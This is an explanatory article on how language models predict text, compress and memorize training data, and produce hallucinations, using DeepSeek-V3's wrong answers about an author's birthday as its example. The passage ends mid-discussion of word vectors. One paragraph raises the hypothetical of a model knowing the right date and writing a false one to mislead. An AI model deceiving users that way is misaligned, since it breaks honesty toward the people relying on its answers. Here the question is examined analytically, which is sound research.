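# How language models represent and compress training text, and why they make fluent errors

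## Next-word prediction and what counts as a fluent error

A language model is a computer program that, given the start of a passage, computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. A chatbot writes its replies by using these probabilities to pick one piece after another. Training on a very large body of text sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine the computation, and the weights keep a partial record of that text. Much of what a model writes from this record is correct, but some of it is false and just as fluent.

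On 11 May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of their first author, Adam Tauman Kalai (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). They added, "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." In three attempts the model answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three were wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Newer models have overtaken DeepSeek-V3, but DeepSeek published its dimensions, so we can follow the birthday question through it with real numbers.

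### From tokens to probabilities

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. In an example from the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), "beautiful" stays whole while the place name "Leiden" becomes "Lei" and "den". DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which starts from the smallest units and keeps merging the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the list reaches a chosen size. The method dates from 1994 and was originally a data compression method. DeepSeek-V3's list has about 129,000 entries. Common words have their own entries, but a rare surname such as Kalai is probably split into two or more tokens.

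The model's whole output at each step is a probability for every token on the list. Multiplying these step by step gives the probability of a complete text:

P(w₁ … wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁ … wₖ₋₁)

Here P(w₂ | w₁) means the probability of the second token given the first. To write a reply, the software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Chat software usually picks at random, choosing more likely tokens more often, so asking the same question three times can produce three different dates. If one date had held 90% of the probability and the app had picked dates in proportion to their probability, three tries would have given three different dates less than 3% of the time. Most likely the model had spread its probability over many dates.

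Between the tokens and the probabilities lies a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. It begins with a lookup. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for it inside the model. According to *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025), DeepSeek-V3's embedding table has 129,280 rows of 7,168 numbers each, or about 927 million weights before any computation has started. The embedding becomes the first state of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. The vector then passes through 61 layers, and each layer adds to it twice. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying models from the inside, write the update in two lines (leaving out some rescaling steps):

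x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so the final vector is the embedding plus the sum of the layers' contributions. Researchers can therefore examine what any single part added. A later layer can still cancel an earlier layer's contribution by adding roughly its negative.

Attention heads compute the attention term, and DeepSeek-V3 has 128 of them per layer. A head compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at only that position and earlier ones. It turns the match scores into weights that sum to 1, then uses these weights to add a mix of information from those positions to the current one. One pair of the head's matrices determines the weights, and another pair determines what information is copied. In the birthday question, the reply starts from the last position of the prompt, where the embedding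 contains nothing about Kalai. His name and the request for the DD-MM format can reach that position only through attention heads.

MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. Each layer multiplies that position's vector by one matrix, passes the results through a non-linear function and multiplies by a second matrix. Each hidden unit between the two matrices, called a neuron, responds when the residual stream matches its input weights, then adds a fixed vector in proportion to its response. Researchers often describe this as a memory of keys and values, where the key detects a pattern and the value supplies the associated content. DeepSeek-V3 divides most of its MLP layers into 257 smaller networks, or "experts", and sends each token through nine of them, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights are active for any one token.

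After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix to get one score per token. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities, which are positive and sum to 1. The design has no separate signal for "no record found", so the model can express this only through tokens, such as those that spell "I don't know". When a question asks for a date, the tokens that begin "I don't know" can become more likely only if others, such as those that begin a date, become less likely.

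### Pretraining and post-training

During pretraining, a program shows the network real text, has it predict each next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and also trained it to predict one token further ahead. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that statements have no "true" or "false" labels at this stage. The network gets examples of fluent language and has to approximate their distribution.

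Training produces a base model, which continues text. Given the birthday question, it might produce a date, but it might as easily produce four more quiz questions, because both occur in documents. During training, the network always predicts from the real preceding text, but in use it has to continue from what it has already written, including any wrong dates.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. DeepSeek first trained its base model further on 1.5 million examples of requests and good responses. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, a rule or a second model scores them, and the training program shifts the weights towards the answers with higher scores. Post-training took about 5,000 of the 2.788 million processor-hours used for the model's final training, or under 0.2%. Most of what DeepSeek-V3 stores about people and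 their birthdays therefore probably comes from pretraining, and post-training probably mainly affects how the model uses it, including whether it ever declines to answer.

### Fluent errors and hallucinations

A fluent error is well-formed, confident-sounding output that is false or does not answer the question. Fluent errors are fairly recent. Older models that predicted each word from counts of short word sequences often wrote nonsense, and *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes that this made their errors easier to detect.

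A hallucination is a fluent error that states a plausible falsehood as fact. OpenAI similarly describes hallucinations as "plausible but false statements". Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible strings into valid ones and errors, and define a model's error rate as the total probability it gives to the errors. They class errors that contain plausible falsehoods as hallucinations. A greeting with spelling mistakes is an error but not a hallucination, and "I don't know" counts as valid. A response to a question with one right answer can therefore be correct, an error or an abstention.

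By this definition 01-01 is a hallucination, because it is a possible date in the requested format, stated without reservation, and wrong. The model gave it even though the prompt allowed it not to answer. Kalai and colleagues trace such answers to facts that the training text mentions once or never. If the model had replied with the correct name of Kalai's university, that would also have been a fluent error, but not a hallucination.

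The literature uses the word more loosely than this, and some related errors have quite different causes. For example, a model may name a company's former head as its current one because that was true when the training text was written. Newer text would correct this kind of error. The example of Kalai's birthday avoids this complication because birthdays do not change.

Mistakes copied from the training text are harder to separate. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025) observes that models absorb inaccurate statements and fiction along with everything else, and have no explicit mechanism for telling truth from falsehood. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists as a hallucination the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. But people have repeated that claim for decades, and a model that repeats it may be reproducing its sources accurately.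 OpenAI's definition would still count it as a hallucination, because it is plausible and false. A narrower definition, which fits the birthday case better, excludes falsehoods that were already in the source text. Kalai and colleagues isolate this narrower problem by assuming error-free training text and proving that a model fitted to it should still produce some errors. The output alone rarely shows where a falsehood came from. In the birthday case, the three dates help a little, because a model that had copied a wrong date would tend to give the same one each time.

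A model's answer can also contradict the user's prompt. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, when the correct answer is 1. Many authors call this an intrinsic hallucination, and call a conflict with the training text or with outside reality an extrinsic one. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes "faithfulness" to the input from "factuality" about the world. The distinction is useful because the two kinds of error are very unlikely to have the same cause. A missing fact explains a wrong birthday, but the DEEPSEEK prompt contained all the information needed to answer correctly.

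A false answer is deliberate deception only if the model represents the right date internally and writes a different one in order to mislead. Nothing about the birthday answers suggests this, and the statistical account that Kalai and colleagues give does not depend on such intent. Still, the output "15-06" alone cannot rule it out, because a model could print those characters whether or not it represented the right date. Finding out whether it did requires examining the model's vectors.

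### Looking inside a model

Researchers can study the inside of a model in four ways. They can read a vector with a probe, switch off part of the model, move a vector from one run to another, or add a vector of their own. Probing shows correlation, while the other three methods can show cause because they change something inside the model and track how the output changes, though each has weaknesses.

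A probe is a simple classifier, often a single matrix, trained to read a property from the model's internal vectors while the model stays fixed. To test whether DeepSeek-V3's residual stream carries a sign that a birthday answer will be wrong, a researcher would save the vector at the last prompt position for thousands of birthday questions, label each by whether the answer was right, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. High accuracy would show that the vectors contain information that predicts errors, though the probe might be reading something that correlates with right answers, such as how famous the person is. It would not show that the model uses this information, a limitation that Van Duijn and colleagues call the "causal gap". Zhang and colleagues rate the causal strength of probing as weak and recommend it for shortlisting layers to test with other methods.

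Ablation means switching off part of a model. The researcher replaces the output of, say, one attention head with zeros or with its average value, and measures how a chosen quantity changes, such as the probability of a particular token. If the probability drops, the head was contributing to it under those conditions. But a large drop can mislead, because later layers may never receive a zero vector in normal operation and may fail for that reason. The absence of a drop can also mislead, because models often carry out a computation redundantly, and another head may compensate for the missing one.

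Activation patching avoids the artificial zeros by taking its replacement from a real run. Van Duijn and colleagues describe it with a clean run, in which the model correctly places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and a corrupted run, in which the prompt concerns the Colosseum or random noise has blurred the tower's name. The researcher repeats the corrupted run but pastes in one vector from the clean run, and computes

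effect = (P_patched − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

where P is the probability of "Paris". If that probability is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.7 after patching, the effect is 0.75: this one vector restored three quarters of what the corruption removed. Kalai's birthday is awkward material for the method, since there is no clean run in which DeepSeek-V3 gets it right. One would have to borrow a run about somebody whose birthday the model does give correctly, and see whether the pasted vector brings that person's date with it.

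*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) calls patching the "gold standard" for causal attribution. Patching takes a lot of compute, since every component needs its own run, and DeepSeek-V3 has 7,808 attention heads. Its results also depend on the prompts, the kind of corruption and the quantity measured. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which applies patching to computer code, repeats a warning from earlier methodological work that a patching result is evidence of a causal contribution under one setup, not a complete explanation of the model's algorithm.

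The last method, steering, adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs. *Negative Before Positive* (2026), a study of how models process positive and negative sentiment, builds such vectors by taking the difference between a model's internal vectors under two contrasting conditions, at the layer identified by patching as most important. Sparse autoencoders, which split internal vectors into simpler components, are another source of directions to try. To study abstention, a researcher could subtract the average vector for questions the model answers from the average for questions it declines, add the result during the birthday question, and see whether the model now writes "I don't know". If it did, the added vector would have caused the change. The experiment wouldn't show whether the model relies on that direction without intervention, because the researcher chose the vector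 and its strength.

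## How predicting text compresses it, and how much the weights keep

Pretraining adjusts a model to give the actual next token a higher probability. The same adjustment reduces the space needed to store text, because a good predictor can be used to compress it. We can therefore measure, in bits, how much a model takes in from its training text and how much it leaves out.

### From probabilities to bits

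If a model gives a token probability p, an ideal code uses log₂(1/p) bits for that token. This is 1 bit at p = 1/2, 3 bits at p = 1/8, and almost 0 bits when p is close to 1. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, comes very close to this ideal by turning a whole text into one binary number.

Suppose the sentence "Birds sing loudly" has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens, giving each a stretch as wide as its probability. Say "Birds" gets the stretch from 0 to 1/2. The sender keeps only that stretch and divides it among the possible second tokens in the same way. The token "sing" gets an eighth of it, say from 16/64 to 20/64. Then "loudly" gets a quarter of what remains, say from 19/64 to 20/64. The final interval is 1/64 wide, and the six binary digits 010011,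 which stand for 19/64, identify it. Adding the bits for each token also gives 1 + 3 + 2 = 6.

The receiver runs the same model, makes the same divisions and looks up where 19/64 falls at each step, which recovers the sentence exactly. With less convenient probabilities the code runs over the ideal by less than two bits for the entire text, however long it is. In general,

code length = Σ log₂ [1 / P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)]

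Dividing this by the number of tokens gives the cross-entropy loss, which pretraining minimizes. Programs usually report the loss in nats, which use the natural logarithm; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Minimizing the loss is therefore the same as minimizing the compressed size of the training text.

If a model's weights hold no information about a person's birthday, the model can do no better than spread its probability evenly over the days of the year. Encoding the birthday then takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. If the model instead reserved half its probability for words such as "unknown", the encoding would take 9.5 bits, because in real documents a date nearly always follows "She was born on". Pretraining thus favors giving high probability to a date coming next, even when the model has no grounds for preferring any particular date.

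### Exact compression with a model's help

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used arithmetic coding with Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (individual weights). This reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia data to 8.3% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. Although Chinchilla was trained mostly on text, it also compressed pieces of photographs more than PNG did and recorded speech more than FLAC did, and those formats were made for images and audio. The exact figures for images and speech differ between the paper's abstract and its main table, but Chinchilla's compression is better in both.

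But the receiver also needs the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, so the weights and compressed text together are 140 times as large as the original. A transformer with only 3.2 million parameters, trained on the first tenth of the file, compressed the whole file to 17.7% of its original size, counting its own weights.

This kind of compression loses nothing, because the code leads the decoder to the actual token even where the model gave another token a higher probability. A chatbot has no such code. When chat software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, it is in effect feeding the decoder coin flips instead of a real file. The decoder still turns these random bits into fluent text, because the model has assigned most of the interval to fluent text. "Birds sing loudly" would come out about once in 64 tries. When DeepSeek-V3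 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, it most likely had a good model of dates but lacked the few bits needed to select the right one, so random bits selected the dates instead.

### How many bits a parameter holds

Without a search tool or a document in the prompt, a chatbot can reproduce its training text only from its weights. In this second sense of compression, the weights are a lossy record of the corpus. Two groups have each measured how much the weights can hold by training small models on invented data whose information content they could calculate.

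Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random data. Each training sequence consisted of 64 tokens drawn evenly from a list of 2,048, which makes 64 × 11 = 704 bits per sequence, with no pattern that a model could exploit. After training, they calculated

memorized bits = bits in the data − bits needed to encode the data using the trained model

As they enlarged the data set, this total rose and then levelled off at what they took to be the model's capacity. That capacity was about 25 million bits for a model with 6.86 million parameters, and roughly 3.6 bits per parameter across sizes. Training at 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra digits stored no data. The models in these capacity tests had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. They used larger models,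 with up to 1.5 billion parameters, to test whether someone could tell from a model's loss that a passage had been in its training data.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual information models can store. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender, and wrote these into English sentences built from templates. One person's attributes carry 47.6 bits, 16 of them from the full birth date. To measure how much a model had stored, they added up its loss on only the names and attribute values, ignoring phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance from". Models of up to half a billion parameters held about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. The models could also use the facts to answer questions if the biographies varied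 in wording.

The two results differ partly because the methods count different things. Random sequences consist entirely of information that has to be memorized, and Morris and colleagues counted every token. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only selected facts, although their models also had to use weights for the surrounding English. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) tested this explanation by scoring the same biography-trained models both ways. For ordinary 16-bit models, a method in the style of Morris and colleagues gave 1.55 to 2.13 times as many bits as counting only selected facts, a range that includes the 1.8-fold difference between 3.6 and 2. They attribute the excess to information about the people beyond the six scored attributes, though they have not broken it down token by token.

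Training time may also matter. With Morris and colleagues' settings, their 6.86-million-parameter model would have trained more than 50,000 times on a data set just large enough to fill it, compared with 1,000 exposures in the other study.

Another measurement is close to the lower figure. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of a finished model. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, the adapter stored 2.00 bits per parameter. The true capacity may be higher, because the largest data set gave the highest reading.

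### The training text against the capacity

With these rates we can compare the size of a model's training text with the capacity of its weights. We should count only the information in the text that general patterns cannot supply. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) fits curves to the loss of several open models as it falls with more context, and the curves level off at 2.35 to 2.70 nats per token on web text. That is 3.4 to 3.9 bits per token, even after a good model has used all the preceding text.

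The table applies both ranges to DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models. The smaller models are Meta's Llama 3 8B and the largest model in a research series that Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) present in *Hubble*.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Room in the weights (bits) | Information in the text (bits) | Text ÷ room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 1.3–2.4 trillion | 50–58 trillion | about 20–40 |
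| Hubble 8B | 8 billion | 500 billion | 16–29 billion | 1.7–1.9 trillion | about 60–120 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 16–29 billion | 51–58 trillion | about 1,800–3,700 |

DeepSeek-V3 can store about 0.09 to 0.16 bits per training token, while a single birthday takes 8.5 bits. The capacity figures are rough because they extrapolate from measurements on models with at most half a billion parameters to one more than a thousand times larger, and because any repeated text means the corpus contains less distinct text than its token count suggests. Still, the estimates would have to be very wrong to close a twentyfold gap.

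The first row counts all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters, including those in experts the model doesn't use for a given token. Two findings support counting them all. Allen-Zhu and Li found that dividing a model into 32 experts reduced its capacity by a factor of only 1.3, although the model used less than 9% of its parameters at a time. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested existing mixture-of-experts models on obscure facts and found that their total parameter counts predicted their scores better than their active parameter counts did.

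### Which text survives

A model that cannot store everything lowers its loss most by storing what recurs. Storing a birthday takes about 8.5 bits once and saves 8.5 bits each time the birthday appears. This is a good use of space for a birthday mentioned 1,000 times, but storing one that appears only once saves about as many bits as it uses. A grammatical regularity may save only a fraction of a bit each time, but it does so billions of times.

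Morris and colleagues saw this shift when they trained models on web text instead of random tokens. The models memorized passages until the data exceeded their capacity. After that, they memorized less of each passage, and their predictions for unseen text started to improve. Once the data set was large and free of duplicates, the models reproduced training passages barely more often than unseen ones, which means they were completing predictable text rather than recalling it.

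This pressure affects skills and facts differently. Bojie Li tested open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters on 1,400 questions, sorted into seven levels of obscurity. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. But newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, within measurement error, even though small models have improved rapidly at reasoning. Li argues that better training can pack a skill into fewer parameters, but a model has to store a fact such as the year a particular museum opened, because it can't be derived. Even the largest open model could not reliably name both the field of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations and one real piece of that person's work.

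Repetition also helps models retain exact wording. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) gave open models the start of passages from their own training data and checked whether they wrote the next 50 tokens word for word. The model Comma did so in 0.9% of attempts when the passage occurred once in the data and in 48.5% when it occurred ten or more times, although only 26 passages were in the second group. For OLMo 3, the rates were 0.2% and 2.8%. The large difference between the two models shows that factors other than the number of copies also matter.

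The size of the corpus also affects how much a model memorizes, as Wei and colleagues showed with the Hubble models. They inserted book passages, test questions and invented biographies into the training text, each a randomly chosen number of times between 1 and 256, and trained matching models without them. When a biography appeared 16 times among 100 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model could pick out a missing detail almost every time if the prompt contained the rest of the biography. It did much worse when given only the person's name. Memorization was weaker when the same number of copies appeared among 500 billion tokens. Timing also mattered, since smaller models given the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training had lost them by the end.

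Language models can memorize some whole books almost word for word. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) went through 200 books, giving each of 14 models 50 tokens at a time and computing the probability that it would write exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%. By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given only the first few words of the Harry Potter novel, the model wrote out a near-perfect copy. For most of the 200 books, however, less than 2% of the text was extractable. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) used models from the same family to rebuild *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from its first 500 tokens. They also found that more popular books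 had higher extraction rates, probably because the training data contained more copies and quotations of them.

A model can store whole books within the capacity limit because a single book is small. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, which take about 271,000 bits at roughly one bit per character. A 70-billion-parameter model has room for 140 billion bits even at the lower rate of two bits per parameter. The limit applies to the total, so a much-repeated novel can fit even though millions of ordinary pages do not.

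Counts of word-for-word matches can overstate or understate how much a model has memorized. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) compared training passages with similar text that the model had not seen, and concluded that 24% of the apparent 10-token extractions from OLMo 2 on Wikipedia were false positives, passages that the model could have predicted anyway. The same method, applied to books, showed that for Llama 3.1 70B a probability of only 10⁻²¹ for a 50-token continuation can be evidence of memorization. That probability is equivalent to 1.4 bits per token, far fewer than web text usually needs, but the model would never produce the passage in practice. A model can therefore hold part of the information in a passage without being able to reproduce it.

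A date mentioned once will usually be in this position or worse. Wei and colleagues found, however, that inserting a test question once among 100 billion tokens raised accuracy on some tests. Still, a model is unlikely to recall a date from a single mention, particularly if the mention comes early in training and the later question contains only a name.

### What goes first when memory shrinks

Reducing a model's capacity is another way to see what it gives up. Paudel and Sheshappanavar trained models on synthetic biographies, restricting each weight in the transformer layers to three values and those in the embedding table and the output matrix to 4 bits. With a well-chosen training schedule, a 25-million-parameter model of this kind held about 0.42 bits of facts per parameter, a quarter of what its 16-bit counterpart held. Lower precision did not reduce knowledge of the sentence templates,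 which was worth between 9.4 and 9.9 bits per token at every level from 16 bits down to three values.

*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports a similar split in finished models after heavy quantization, which rounds each weight to a few bits. The small models it tested still wrote rare words that they could no longer define.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar observed a stranger failure under the schedule that most developers of such models use. The 25-million-parameter models never learned to predict a person's birth month. At first they gave the twelve months about equal probability, for a loss of about 2.5 nats, but late in training this loss jumped to between 6 and 16 nats. A loss of 6 means a typical probability of a quarter of one percent for the true month, so the models had become confident in wrong months. Measured capacity fell to 9% of the 16-bit model's, but this figure exaggerates the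 damage, because the formula subtracts the penalty for the month from the bits stored for other attributes, which had barely changed. Perplexity, a standard summary of the loss, rose by a factor of less than 1.6, so a developer who looked only at the final loss could have missed the problem.

These experiments used tiny models and invented people, but their results fit the capacity estimates. Sentence patterns recur so often that a model retains them under almost any shortage of memory, while it loses details about individuals. It still writes a well-formed sentence with a date in it, but gets the date wrong. A theorem discussed later makes part of this argument exact by linking limited memory to the acceptance of false statements.

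### Whether compression favours truth

If training finds short descriptions of its data, this compression could plausibly push a model towards true statements. The correct answers to a thousand multiplications all follow from one short rule, while a thousand random mistakes have to be stored one by one.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random. In another, a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem. Krestnikov then measured

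share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P over all possible false answers]

A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. The sum in the denominator matters because many earlier studies compared the correct answer with only one wrong answer. A model that divides its probability among twelve errors can pass that test even if the errors together are more probable than the correct answer.

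With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct answers 59.0% of the probability. The one-against-one comparison would have given 77.6%. Smaller models showed no preference on this data set, but they also gave some probability to answers that never occurred in training, which could hide a small preference. When one false rule produced the errors, the correct answers' share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size, and close to 50% when Krestnikov compared only answers of equal length. The models did not favour the correct rule over the main false ones.

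The compression argument predicts this contrast, so Krestnikov tried to show that compression was the cause. Krestnikov first replaced the single false rule with two, three, five or ten, chosen at random for each problem. This makes the errors harder to describe, so the correct share should have risen, but it stayed at 48% with two rules and fell to 39% with ten. Krestnikov then kept one false rule but made it longer by having it draw on a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored numbers. The correct shares were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively. In both experiments the older one-against-one measures rose steeply, and an earlier version of the paper used the first rise as its main evidence. Krestnikov has withdrawn that claim and now treats compression as a motivation for the experiments, not a demonstrated mechanism.

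The share did depend on whether the model could predict which error would occur. In models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer's share was 55% to 57% when errors were random and 43% to 45% when a digit visible in the problem determined the error. Lower confidence in the correct answer might explain part of this drop, and in the one model size reported in detail, the correct answer still beat the specific error used in training by about 65 to 35. The simplest false rule in the second attempt, which had a single stored number, is an unexplained exception to the main pattern because it lost to the truth, at 55.6%.

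Training on conflicting text seems to give a modest advantage to whatever is more predictable, so truth benefits only when the errors follow no consistent pattern. Popular misconceptions are consistent. If thousands of pages repeat that the Great Wall is visible from space, training a model to predict the next token does nothing to correct the claim. Frequency can also easily outweigh correctness. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, Krestnikov's models preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs. Training favors correct birthdays even less than correct arithmetic, because no rule connects one person's birthday to another's, and a wrong date is as easy to store as the right one. This evidence comes from small models and mostly from formal mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial systems.

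### The "blurry JPEG" comparison

The best-known account of language models as lossy compression is science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's essay *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, published in The New Yorker in February 2023. The JPEG format saves space by discarding fine detail from images. Chiang suggested that ChatGPT does the same to the text of the web, and that its false statements are compression artifacts, plausible filler in place of lost detail. Bojie Li similarly calls today's leading models "compressed images of the expert discourse of their era".

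The measurements above support Chiang's view where facts are concerned. The training text is many times larger than the weights can store, and rare details are lost first. It is also true, as people usually reply, that a model does more than keep a degraded copy, since it can answer questions that no document answers. When Krestnikov trained models without any false rule, the larger ones put at least 96% of the measured probability on the right answer to problems that were not in their training data. Chiang had allowed for this possibility. He noted that the most efficient way to compress a million worked sums is to learn arithmetic, and he took GPT-3's failures with large numbers as a sign that it had not done so. That was a reasonable reading of a 2020 model, but it no longer describes what training can achieve.

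The same dispute appears in the copyright lawsuits over AI. According to Cooper and colleagues, authors who sue describe models as giant copying machines, while the companies say that the weights contain only statistical correlations. For Llama 3.1 70B, the first description is nearly right about *1984*, and the second about most of the other books tested. A JPEG preserves the parts of a picture far more evenly than the model preserves these books.

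The word "blurry" also misleads because a blurred photograph shows where detail is missing. Chiang's essay opens with a better comparison. In 2013, a Xerox photocopier copied the floor plan of a house and labelled all three rooms as 14.13 square metres, when only one of them was. To save space, the machine had stored similar-looking patches of the page once and reused them, so the wrong numbers came out sharp. DeepSeek-V3's "15-06" is an error of this kind, except that the uncertainty was probably present in the model's probabilities and was hidden when the software printed only one date.

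## How text becomes vectors, and what distance and direction mean

The Xerox machine copied the wrong room sizes because the printed numbers looked alike. Similarity also matters inside a language model, which turns every token into a vector. Words used in similar ways tend to get vectors that are close together, and some differences in meaning correspond to a consistent direction. Both patterns come from the statistics of the training text, but they only partly explain wrong answers.

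### From a table entry to a meaning in context

The embedding table gives a token the same starting vector wherever it occurs, so "bank" starts with the same numbers in "They moored the boat and climbed the bank" and "She took the cheque to the bank". Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, the first for landscape and the second for money, and "bank" started at (2, 2). In the first sentence, attention heads copy information from "moored" and "boat" and add (2, −2), giving (4, 0). In the second, they copy information from "cheque" and add (−2, 2), giving (0, 4). Real models use thousands of numbers, and a meaning is usually spread over many of them.

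In "The bank was muddy", attention heads at "bank" cannot read "muddy" because it comes later, so the model has to work out which kind of bank is meant at later positions. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *On Entity Identification in Language Models* by giving models each sentence twice and taking the vector from the second copy, which comes after the whole first copy. In Llama-2 7B, which has 32 layers, the vectors for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at the start and clearly separate by layer 8. Over the same layers, a score for how well the vectors separated entities that share a name rose from 0.38 to 0.87, where 1 would be complete separation.

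The table also doesn't encode word order. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, adds a second vector for each position in the text. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) shows that these position vectors form a helix. Llama models instead rotate the vectors that attention heads compare, by an angle that depends on position.

### From the final vector to probabilities

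The output matrix has one row per token, so each token has an output vector, u, as well as its embedding. (Some models use the same numbers for both.) The model takes the final vector at the current position, h, and computes its dot product with every output vector:

score = h · u = h₁u₁ + h₂u₂ + …

P(token) = exp(score) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

The second line is the softmax function. Suppose the text so far is "The vet examined the", the final vector is (2, 1), and the vocabulary has only three tokens.

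| Token | Output vector | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | (1.5, 0.5) | 3.5 | 33.1 | 54% |
| dog | (1.5, 0.3) | 3.3 | 27.1 | 44% |
| bank | (−0.5, 1) | 0 | 1.0 | 2% |

The score for "cat" minus the score for "dog" is h · (u_cat − u_dog) = (2, 1) · (0, 0.2) = 0.2. Tokens with nearly the same output vector therefore get nearly the same score, unless h has a large component in the direction of the difference between their vectors.

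### Why words with similar uses end up close

Training produces this closeness without any labels for meaning. After each prediction, the training program changes every token's output vector by

step size × (target − P) × h

where the target is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all others. A token's vector thus moves towards the contexts in which it occurs, and away from contexts in which the model gave it too much probability.

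Suppose the same three tokens all start with output vectors at (0, 0), so that each has a probability of 1/3. The context "The vet examined the" has the vector (1, 0), and is followed by "cat" half the time and "dog" half the time. The context "She borrowed money from the" has the vector (0, 1), and is always followed by "bank". After one step of size 1, averaged over what follows each context, "cat" and "dog" are both at (0.17, −0.33), while "bank" is in the opposite direction, at (−0.33, 0.67). If the vectors had started at random points, further steps would still have brought the scores of "cat" and "dog" together in the vet context, because the program lowers whichever score is too high for how often the word occurs there. A similar process shapes the embeddings in the lookup table, since two words that lead to similar continuations need to affect the layers above in similar ways.

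Researchers worked out much of this with simpler models. Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released in 2013, has no layers and gives each word one fixed vector, plus a second vector for its role as a neighbour. The training program moves a window through the text. It raises the dot product of word pairs that occur near each other and lowers it for k randomly drawn pairs. In 2014, Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed what this converges to if the vectors have enough dimensions:

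wᵢ · cⱼ = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))] − log k

Here wᵢ is the vector of word i, cⱼ is the neighbour vector of word j, and P(i, j) is the probability of finding the two together. The first term on the right is called pointwise mutual information. If "king" and "throne" would appear together by chance once in a billion pairs but actually do so 50 times, their pointwise mutual information is log 50, or about 3.9. Training a word2vec model therefore amounts to factorizing a large table of co-occurrence statistics, which means approximating it by the product of two much narrower tables.

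Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that the narrow tables cannot hold everything, so the vectors keep the strongest patterns. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reports that each added dimension brings in finer detail. The first few dimensions would then separate animals from tools, and later ones would separate two breeds of dog.

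Co-occurrence also explains the best-known result about word vectors, that king − man + woman lands close to queen. Suppose that for every neighbouring word c,

P(c | king) / P(c | queen) ≈ P(c | man) / P(c | woman)

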